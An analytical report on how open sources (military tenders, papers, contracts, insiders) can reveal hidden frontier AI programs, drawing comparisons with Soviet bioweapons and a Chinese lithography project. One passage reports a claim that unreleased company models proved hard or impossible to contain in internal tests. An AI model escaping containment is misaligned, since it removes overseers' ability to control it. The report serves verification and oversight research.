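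Use is the hardest to establish from tenders alone. According to SpaceDaily, an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report concluded from PLA procurement documents that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek. This is very probably correct, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and a unit could install one in an afternoon. A request for an H100 is much weaker evidence of use, because the buyer still has to find someone willing to sell the chip illegally, pay for it and get it into a working server.

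Officials can learn a lot from procurement requests about what the PLA intends to do with language models, but to punish a smuggler they need proof of delivery, preferably with a serial number that Nvidia can trace to the chip's first buyer.

### How far sixteen chips go

Suppose the PLA laboratory did receive its sixteen H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. In practice, a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the sixteen chips could perform

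16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²² operations.

Epoch AI has estimated how many operations it took to train many well-known models, and three of its estimates give a sense of scale.

| Model | Training operations | Time the sixteen chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | About a year and a half |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | About 17 years |
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 2,500 years |

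Training Grok 4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as the laboratory could do in 90 days. If the computing used to train frontier models has since grown fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, the ratio is now closer to 100,000. Colossus 2 could do the laboratory's 90 days of work in less than a minute and a half.

Even at full speed for a whole year, the sixteen chips would perform only ten times as many operations, a thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4. Combining many requests would make more difference. If 500 PLA buyers had each asked for sixteen H100s, received all of them and put them in one building, those 8,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, a 2023 model. But the real requests came from separate buyers over about three years, and many were for weaker chips.

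Sixteen H100s are more than enough to adapt an existing model, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters and 100,000 dialogue records. If each record contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through the records would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 20 minutes on the laboratory's chips. A military user who wants a model that summarizes intelligence reports does not need a frontier training run or a purchase large enough to attract attention.

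These tenders are therefore good evidence that restricted chips are reaching listed universities and that PLA units want to run commercial language models. No order found in them has yet come close to the size a frontier program would need, which is at least tens of thousands of chips, with a building and power supply to match.

The absence of such an order is not very reassuring, because tenders probably don't cover most of the chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in the country. That would be around a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. The purchases and rentals for which Baptista gives chip counts total fewer than 100 chips. If the estimate is even roughly right, nearly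 all of the restricted chips in China reached their users without a reported tender, and those chips could supply several frontier programs.

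## Have these methods ever found a hidden frontier AI program?

No publicly known search of papers, patents, job advertisements or tenders has led to a hidden frontier AI program. An intelligence agency that found one would probably keep quiet about it, so the methods may have done better than the public record suggests.

The clearest exposure of a secret program in this area concerns chipmaking rather than AI models. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and export rules keep them out of China. According to Asia Times (2025), Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. The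 prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

A project that large presumably left traces in hiring and purchasing records, but it became public because people talked. TelecomLive's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a reprint of the Reuters story, attributes its account of how the team built the machine to "two people with knowledge of the project". The team had finished the prototype in early 2025, most of a year before the story appeared.

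The table lists the main finds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

| What came to light | Main source | Delay | Was the owner hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese exascale supercomputers | Papers and a conference talk | Months | Only from the official ranking |
| ChatBIT, a military language model | A paper | Over four months | No |
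| PLA requests for language models and restricted chips | Tenders | Months to years | No, though the notices left out many details |
| Restricted chips at listed universities | Procurement records | Weeks to months | Not the purchase, but the chips' origin was unclear |
| DeepSeek's progress | Papers and interviews | 21 months from its first announcement to the shock | Mostly not |
| State-backed AGI work in Wuhan | Official announcements | Four years | No |
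| The Shenzhen chipmaking machine | People | Most of a year | Yes |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | People and company statements | Unknown | Partly |
| An Israeli military language model | People and a conference talk | Months | Yes |

Most of these finds came from documents, but mainly where the owner had chosen to publish something. People exposed the programs that owners were seriously trying to hide. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and journalists are more likely to hear about secrets from people than to run large searches of tenders. Still, there is no public example of software flagging an unknown program and later evidence confirming it, which is the result that would matter most.

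### The surprise at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is probably the best-known miss, although it was never a hidden program. Its owner, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models. A month later the founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the new company in an interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). DeepSeek published its first major paper in January 2024. In May its V2 model cost users about a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and China's largest technology companies cut their own prices in response.

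ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated a second interview with Liang, from July 2024, and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The translation was published before the market shock of January 2025, as ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it on 31 December. Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities, and was limited mainly by a shortage of advanced chips, not money. An analyst studying a secret program would be unlikely to learn any of this.

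Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said that DeepSeek had surprised them. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, blames the surprise on a lack of attention. It points out that Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, describing its AGI plans and its new 1,950-square-meter office. It also argues that analysts should have been watching Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year towards computing costs.

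The V2 paper was a much better clue than the office or the subsidy. Many start-ups have an office that size, and Hangzhou's subsidy was not specific to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's translation quotes the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis as saying that the paper "may be the best one of the year". The best public evidence was therefore technical, and it took a specialist to recognize its importance.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek’s Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* notes that AI companies and stock analysts closely follow rivals' papers, yet DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them too. Its first explanation is that they assumed the American lead was insurmountable. American Affairs similarly says that many observers thought China incapable of such advances "against available evidence". Better software would have helped people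 who never saw the papers, but not those who saw them and didn't believe a Chinese company could catch up.

The surprise was partly excusable, because DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and the clues are easier to pick out now that everyone knows which one succeeded. The shock was also somewhat exaggerated. Fist told Congress in April 2025 that DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the leaders. Zegart and Johnston point out that the widely quoted training cost of $6 million covered only the final run.

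DeepSeek apparently did keep some information private, mainly about its hardware. It acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, but an outside estimate quoted by ChinaTalk was 50,000 or more chips from the newer Hopper family. If all of those were as fast as the H100, DeepSeek would have had about 16 times the computing power it acknowledged. In June 2025 a US official alleged that the company had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. DeepSeek's papers and interviews were not enough to establish how many chips it had or whether the official's allegation was true.

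DeepSeek's public record was enough to show that the company was worth watching, but it was a poor guide to how much computing power it had. Zegart and Johnston reconstructed its researchers' career histories only in February 2025, after the shock. They could have started a year earlier with the 86 researchers named on the first paper, if anyone had thought the company important enough to study.

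### Is China running a secret AGI project?

Public research has produced no confirmed evidence of a hidden frontier AI program. Researchers disagree mainly about how important AGI is to the Chinese government, and both sides rely largely on public statements by Chinese officials, companies and scientists.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project within the Communist Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. A 2023 CSET study found that the institute had recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, had told senior state bodies that the work was as important as "two bombs, one satellite",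 the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

In another 2023 study, CSET checked China's stated interest in AGI against scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers concerned routine applications, but a significant number described work that could lead towards AGI, and CSET concluded that the interest was genuine. Publications are useful for checking a public claim like this because a government can announce a goal without funding any work on it, but such a check can't show whether there is also a secret project.

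Other researchers think AGI matters less to Beijing. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, wide adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because they have fewer chips. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, takes a middle position, saying that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it does in Silicon Valley.

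China's latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate subjects, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. That makes it harder to argue that officials use the Chinese term for AGI only to mean versatile software. But the same article describes the pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement, unlike the secret Manhattan Project. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". When companies talk this openly, a job advertisement or grant that mentions AGI no longer signals anything unusual.

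Two uses of the phrase "Manhattan Project" can be mistaken for evidence of a secret Chinese AGI project. Chan uses it for China's effort to make its own chips, which includes the Shenzhen prototype. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a U.S. "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

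The most detailed account of a state-backed AGI effort is about a project that its sponsors announced publicly. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe a plan that Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a local development zone announced in May 2021. A Peking University institute joined in 2022 and began to build a "large-scale social simulator", software that models how people in a city behave. Hannas and colleagues assembled this account from Chinese newspapers, city government notices and the institutes' own websites. They write that the project, like DeepSeek's earlier work, had attracted no attention outside China.

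They also suggest that it could matter far more than DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with the computing power they report. Wuhan's main AI computing center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equal to about 400 H100s if the figure refers to the arithmetic normally used for training. The whole city was projected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, equal to about 30,000 H100s, or 2 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Hannas and colleagues argue that AI may be able to learn from the physical world and from people instead of relying on ever-larger models. If they are right, a search for huge chip orders would miss the most important work.

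Researchers had proposed closer monitoring well before DeepSeek's success. In July 2022, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* introduced a pilot project using open sources to follow China's progress towards more general AI, and identified about 30 organizations doing relevant work. Almost three years later, Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI.

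### What American contracts show

The United States also publishes many government contracts, so a foreign analyst could use the same methods to look for American programs. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026, compared with 489 from the previous 20 months.

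| | Contracts from January 2022 to September 2023 | Contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 489 | 1,743 |
| Money the government had committed | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Maximum potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Defense Department's share of potential value | 95% | 98.9% |

The potential value is a poor measure of spending. Most of it comes from contracts in which the government sets prices separately for each order, and the government may never place many of those orders. So far it has committed only about 8 percent of the total. The search also counts the full value of any contract that mentions AI, even if AI is a small part of the work.

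Denford and colleagues count 657 Defense Department contracts in their 2024 analysis, more than the 489 in the entire dataset. The figure may include contracts from their first study. If so, the department's 1,319 contracts in the latest analysis may also be a running total, and the growth since 2024 would be smaller than it looks.

A keyword search can also miss AI purchases. CSET found 806 US contracts that mentioned AI or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005, and thought this was probably an undercount. In the same collection, 827 contracts mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An agency can run AI on Azure without mentioning AI in the contract.

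Defense contracts were also less likely to state a price. Among purchases from DataRobot, an AI software company, CSET found twice as many contracts from the Defense Department as from the Department of Homeland Security, but Homeland Security's disclosed spending was seven times as high. Ranking the agencies by disclosed spending might therefore put them in the wrong order.

Some contracts are even harder to find. The public database omits classified contracts and releases Defense Department records only after a 90-day delay. The department can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Some go through a consortium, a group of companies with a single manager, and the public record may list the manager but not the company doing the work. The government publishes the total intelligence budget, roughly $100 billion a year, but not how much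 of it pays for AI.

The Pentagon's best-known AI agreements were public. In June 2025 it announced an other transaction agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities", worth up to $200 million, with only about $2 million committed at the start. A month later it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. Outsiders knew the companies and the maximum price, but little about what the models would do.

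They learned more about the limits on military use when one of the relationships broke down publicly than they had from the announced price. Denford and colleagues recount that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labeled the company a supply chain risk.

Contracts are also a poor place to look for an American frontier program. The leading companies don't depend on the government for money, so a foreign analyst could read every federal contract and still miss the country's most powerful models. Federal agencies committed just under $3 billion a year to the contracts that Denford and colleagues found, well below the estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

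### Models that companies keep to themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than those they had released. Some employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

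Mills attributed this to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, not to documents. That is an unusually large number of sources for such a story, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and outsiders can't test the models. Some sources also wanted the companies to change course, which gave them a reason to emphasize the danger. The companies' responses did not establish the size of the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

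There were public signs that stronger models existed. Anthropic had described such a model in August. In November one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that the mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude. A published result that no public model could have produced is a useful indirect signal, and software could look for more of them. But software can find such a result only if the model's owner lets someone publish it.

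Financial documents can show roughly how much a company spends on unreleased work, as the MiniMax and Z.ai filings did. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should make more such information available, because listed companies have to publish regular accounts. But two companies could spend the same amount and end up with very different models. Outsiders can currently learn what an unreleased model can do only from test results the company provides or from someone who has used the model.

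That makes employees a more important source than any database for this kind of program, but an unreliable one. Staff at an American company risk their jobs and possibly a lawsuit if they talk to a reporter. People in a classified project risk prison, and those in an authoritarian state may also endanger their families. The Shenzhen story shows that such people do sometimes talk, but a monitoring system can't depend on it.

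### Other countries

The largest published searches for AI programs cover China and the United States, so they provide no evidence about hidden programs in Russia, Iran or the Gulf states.

In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. The reporters spoke to people who knew about the project, but a former military intelligence technologist had also described it in a little-noticed public talk the year before. Software that transcribed and searched conference videos might have found the project earlier. The model was a secret tool for Arabic intelligence work, and nothing in the reports suggested that it was close to the frontier.

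Scientific papers have been more useful for monitoring North Korea. In January 2024 Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, published a review of the country's AI research on the website 38 North. Kim found work on subjects including war-game simulation and nuclear reactor safety. As with the Chinese military papers, the scientists had published the research themselves, so the review revealed some of what they were allowed to discuss.

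## How can a government keep a program out of the public record?

A government can conceal a program in four main ways. It can withhold records, for example by classifying them or by inviting a few trusted suppliers to bid instead of advertising the contract. It can disguise the program behind a civilian organization, a vague title or a company that buys on its behalf. It can close databases to foreigners while keeping them open to its own citizens. It could also hide the real records among many false or worthless ones.

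The simplest way is to withhold information. Secret defence patents and the wartime silence on fission are examples. But a large program needs buildings, staff and supplies that outsiders can notice, so governments often disguise it too.

### Biological weapons behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in the late 1920s. By the 1950s CIA analysts were looking for the program in open sources, much as analysts do today, but people did all the reading. Lexow and Hoptman describe the search in *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a CIA article written after 1959. Analysts searched the Soviet biological and medical literature for papers that censors seemed to have cut and for research that no public health problem could explain. They found signs only of defensive work and attributed the lack of evidence of offensive work to good censorship.

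The analysts mainly suspected Vozrozhdeniya, an island in the Aral Sea that a former German intelligence officer had named as a test site. They studied the region's fishing, transport, geology and weather, and learned almost nothing about the island. But Soviet authors had written just as little about the sea's other islands, so the gap was weak evidence of concealment. Aerial photographs in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings and what looked like five test sites. But the analysts saw no sign of the airfield they expected, and people seemed to live on a smaller island downwind. Lexow and Hoptman eventually reasoned that an advanced program would have been discovered by then, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programs had been, and assumed the effort was limited.

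The analysts were wrong to doubt that the island was a test site for biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that it became one in 1936, closed during the Second World War and reopened in the 1950s. Censorship had hidden the program so well that the analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was small.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons but has no verification system. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons program. To hide the new work, it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for medicines and biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites, and that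 the organization employed at least 50,000 people at its height. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) counts just under 40 facilities and about 30,000 people who worked on weapons. The figures may differ partly because Davis includes workshops and garages.

A presentation from the University of Maryland (2019) describes layered cover stories, which the Soviets called legends. In the outermost story, an institute did civilian research. Staff who learned more heard that the work was military but defensive. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that it was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, though many others guessed the work was offensive. Smithson interviewed scientists who had taken what seemed to be ordinary research jobs and then found it odd that they were forbidden to talk to colleagues in neighboring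 laboratories.

An outsider studying Biopreparat's public activities would have found a real manufacturer, because many of its sites sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. Soviet scientific papers were a little more revealing. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a heavily censored memorandum, drew partly on published biotechnology research to estimate that the Soviets might have tested prototype weapons as early as 1981. It mentions a paper by Moscow researchers on an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularemia, an infectious disease. Such strains are also ordinary laboratory tools, so the paper alone was weak evidence.

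The memorandum also described how secret laboratories could keep small cultures and send them to civilian factories, which could switch to making weapons within days or weeks. This description was close to the truth, and it came four years before anyone senior defected. But the CIA could not firmly connect the research with known weapons tests. It is also unclear how much of the account came from open sources, because the public version leaves out most of the evidence.

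The Soviets also had to explain an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Smithson recounts that US military intelligence soon had reports from four informants, including a doctor who had heard that the victims' symptoms did not fit that story. But Western governments had closed intelligence desks and lost specialists after the United States ended its own program in 1969. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979.

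The program came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. (Most accounts give October, but Raymond Zilinskas gives March.) Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in May 1990, and their experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the program's main historians, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, learned far more from interviews with former scientists and other witnesses than from declassified documents.

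### The chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

The Chinese project to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine used some of the same methods. Its team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML. One of them was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, according to a person familiar with his recruitment. Inside the laboratory, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. A second source confirmed to Reuters that recruits received false identity cards. Both sources are anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

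People outside the compound were not supposed to know what the engineers were building or that they were there. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the extent of the work. Many staff on its chip projects slept on site during the week, and the company restricted phones for the more sensitive teams. The project took parts from older ASML machines and sometimes bought through chains of intermediary companies to hide the final buyer.

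Reuters also found a good deal in public documents:

| Public document | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Patent filings | A Shanghai institute's team under Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light in 18 months |
| A recruitment notice from March 2025 | An optics institute in Changchun offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with PhDs |
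| Government policy documents | Chip experts who moved from abroad could get signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) |
| Listings on an auction site | Sellers in China were offering older ASML equipment as late as October 2025 |

A careful analyst could have worked out from these that China was spending heavily on this technology and which institutes were involved. But nothing in them showed that a prototype existed, that it was in Shenzhen or that it worked. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, but the prototype was already producing extreme ultraviolet light. The forecast may still prove right about working chips. A hidden AI program could leave a similar record, with many papers and job notices about large models but nothing about the model being kept secret.

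Intermediaries can hide a buyer more easily than they can hide the size of an order. In 1988 Iraq's Ministry of Health bought 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, from a British company. Smithson explains that the ministry was a cover for the country's biological weapons team, which received the shipment. Inspectors later realized that 40 tons was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use. An intermediary that orders 20,000 AI chips would also stand out unless it looked like a company that would need that many, but this cover is easier to find than Iraq's was because many AI companies fit that description.

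### When a government closes its databases

In spring 2023 foreign researchers began to lose access to Chinese databases they had used for years. Chinese authorities had restricted or cut off records including company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. CNKI, China's main academic database, warned foreign institutions in late March that they would lose access to some of its contents. The reported reason was a directive from the security services, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*.

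The Journal reported that American think tanks had helped provoke the closures. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, list the subjects the Journal named as military-civil fusion, the PLA's chip purchases and the Thousand Talents Plan. If the report is right, researchers who publish what they find in a database may cause its owner to close it. Think tanks can't easily protect a source by keeping quiet, as an intelligence agency can, because their purpose is to publish.

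The subjects and the timing fit this explanation. CSET had published its study of the PLA's AI contracts, along with the notices, less than two years before. CSET's response, *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese*, confirmed that the Journal had named CSET and that CSET's access to CNKI had changed in March.

But the evidence for Beijing's motive is weaker than it looks, because most of these accounts repeat the same Wall Street Journal report. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) and The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) both rely on it too. There is also a more bureaucratic explanation. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* connects the CNKI suspension to a security review under rules on sending data abroad, which had come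 fully into force in September 2022. Foreign companies had already lost most of the ship-position signals from stations on the Chinese coast in late 2021, soon after China's Data Security Law took effect. A government worried only about studies of its military would also have had little reason to restrict statistical yearbooks.

The PLA went on publishing, which is the strongest evidence against a simple link. CSET's collection of AI-related requests runs to the end of 2024, well after the closures. Northwestern Polytechnical University published its purchase of two H200 chips in October 2026, although it had been on the US Entity List for 25 years and had good reason to expect attention.

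Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer online. They don't say who removed them, and procurement websites often delete old notices anyway. The think tanks' reports probably hastened restrictions that Beijing already had other reasons to impose, but the PLA still advertises its requests.

Researchers could test this better by comparing similar websites, but nobody seems to have done so. For example, if analysts had cited five provincial procurement sites and ignored five others, and the cited ones closed much sooner, publication would be the likely cause.

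Researchers can protect a source by identifying fewer of its documents, but readers then have to take the findings on trust, as they do with the study by Probasco and colleagues. Analysts can also save copies of records before publishing their findings, which protects the evidence they already have but not their access to new notices.

Losing in-person access may be more serious than losing databases. Loeb, an interviewee, told The China Project that online research could never replace time in the country and contact with its people, and that both had become harder long before 2023. People exposed both the Soviet and Shenzhen programs, which supports this view.

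### Hiding a program in noise

A government can hide real papers and purchasing notices among convincing fakes, which language models can now write at almost no cost. Suppose software flags 50 notices a month, and analysts read them all and find five that deserve investigation. If the government adds 450 fakes a month that the software also flags, the share of flagged notices that deserve investigation falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Analysts who can still read only 50, chosen at random, will find on average one real case every two months instead of five a month.

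No government is publicly known to have published fake papers to hide an AI program. Fake papers are already common, mainly because researchers need publications to advance their careers. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, many of them linked to organized fraud. A search for AI work has to deal with such papers even if no government intended to mislead anyone.

Fake tenders would be harder to keep up. Real companies would spend time preparing bids and would soon stop trusting the buyer. A fake purchase also leaves no record in a supplier's accounts and no later contract for repairs. Language models make fake notices easier to write, but analysts could also use them to check thousands of notices for these connections. Many genuine requests also lead to no purchase, however, and a strict filter would discard those along with the fakes.

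False signals can also alarm a rival. In the 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union misleading information about its biological weapons, and after ending its program in 1969 it spread the story that the work secretly continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists, because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The effect is uncertain, since none of the available Politburo documents mention the deception, according to the University of Maryland presentation. Still, a government that invented AI projects to confuse foreign analysts would risk persuading other governments to start real ones.

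### The price of secrecy

A government that stops advertising its contracts will usually attract fewer bidders and pay more. Suppose that each supplier's cost for a job is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12 million yuan, and that competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost among the bidders. With *n* bidders, the expected price in millions of yuan is

8 + 4 × 2 / (*n* + 1).

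With six bidders, the price is about 9.1 million yuan, and with two it is about 10.7 million, or 17 percent more. A rich state can afford the difference, but it may lose more by never hearing from the best supplier, because a closed tender reaches only companies that the buyer already knows.

Hiring is also slower when a recruiter can't describe the job. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's staff since at least 2020, and the Shenzhen project needed years and very large bonuses to assemble its team. For an AI program, the money would matter less than the time. Bonuses of 4 million yuan for 300 specialists would cost 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million), which is little compared with what a frontier program spends on computing. But the Shenzhen project could recruit ASML retirees, who had less to lose professionally. The frontier AI industry is young and has few retired engineers,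 so a secret project would have to hire people whose colleagues would notice they had left.

Secrecy also makes research less efficient. Soviet scientists could not discuss problems with colleagues in the laboratory next door, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Officials sometimes gave the same project to several institutes to see which had the best idea. This can produce good results, but it means paying for the same work several times.

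Leaders also have more trouble controlling a program when hardly anyone is allowed to know about it. According to the University of Maryland presentation, only four people in Mikhail Gorbachev's government "know everything". In the late 1980s the Politburo set an 18-month timetable for destroying the weapons stockpile, but the military and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions. The presentation also describes a program with enormous capacity for research and production but weak plans for delivering the weapons. A more open program might have faced questions about that gap much sooner.

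These problems did not stop the Soviet program from producing advanced science. Smithson reports that Western visitors, though appalled, marveled at what its scientists had done with poor equipment. Secrecy restricted what left the program much more than what entered it, and Soviet scientists could still read foreign journals. Researchers on a secret AI project could likewise read published papers and download open models, although they would learn less about the newest methods now that the leading companies publish so little.

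### Which AI programs could afford it?

The price of secrecy depends mostly on what a program already has when it starts.

| | Small team inside a known AI company | New state project |
|---|---|---|
| People | A dozen or so existing employees | Hundreds of recruits who have to leave other jobs |
| Chips and power | A share of the company's data centers | New purchases, and perhaps a new site |
| Cover | Almost none needed, because such companies already keep research secret | A front organization, which may have to do some real civilian work |
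| People who might talk | A few colleagues | Staff, families, suppliers and neighbors |

A rough calculation makes the last row more precise. The Soviet program employed about 65,000 people at its height, and Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Biopreparat was created. If average employment was between half the peak and the full peak, the program had used roughly 500,000 to 1 million person-years of work before a senior insider exposed it. Reuters says the Chinese effort involved thousands of engineers over six years. If there were 3,000 of them, insiders exposed it after about 18,000 person-years.

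Suppose a secret AI project employs 300 people for three years, or 900 person-years. If exposure is equally likely in every person-year, the project's chance of exposure is about 5 percent at the Chinese rate and less than 0.2 percent at the Soviet rate. For a 20-person team working for the same time, the chance would be about 0.3 percent even at the Chinese rate.

Each rate comes from a single event, so the true figures could be very different. The rates are probably too high for secret programs in general, because the calculation can't include programs that nobody has exposed. On the other hand, AI researchers have more foreign friends and more ways to contact them than Soviet biologists did. The calculation still suggests that a project of a few hundred people could stay secret for long enough to matter, at least from anyone who relied on insiders to reveal it.

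A new state project would still have to obtain tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them. The cheapest way would be to use a company that already has both. The Soviet Union had to build dozens of facilities that looked like a civilian industry, but the United States and China already have AI companies with large data centers, skilled staff and commercial reasons for secrecy. A state with the cooperation of such a company could start a hidden program without placing any unusual orders or job advertisements. Searches of tenders and hiring are therefore more likely to find a program in a country that has no such company and has to build everything from scratch.

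## How much does a match prove, and how much does silence?

A match proves more when hidden programs are common and false alarms are rare. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the two. In words, the odds that a flagged organization hides a program equal the odds before the search, multiplied by how much more often the search flags real programs than innocent organizations:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a flag if there is a program ÷ chance of a flag if there is none)

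The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it turns up equally often either way.

### One flag

Suppose software screens 20,000 institutes and companies, two of which hide a program. The software flags 90 percent of real programs and 1 percent of innocent organizations, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 90. That would be an excellent result, better than NukeLM's on the much easier task of recognizing papers about the nuclear fuel cycle.

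The odds before the search are 2 to 19,998, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 90 gives about 1 to 111. The search should produce 1.8 real finds and 200 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real.

Such a flag is still useful. A flagged organization has a nearly 1 in 100 chance of hiding a program, up from 1 in 10,000, and the list shrinks from 20,000 names to about 200, which a small team could investigate. But the flag would be a very poor basis for sanctions, because about 99% of the organizations on that shorter list would not be hiding a program.

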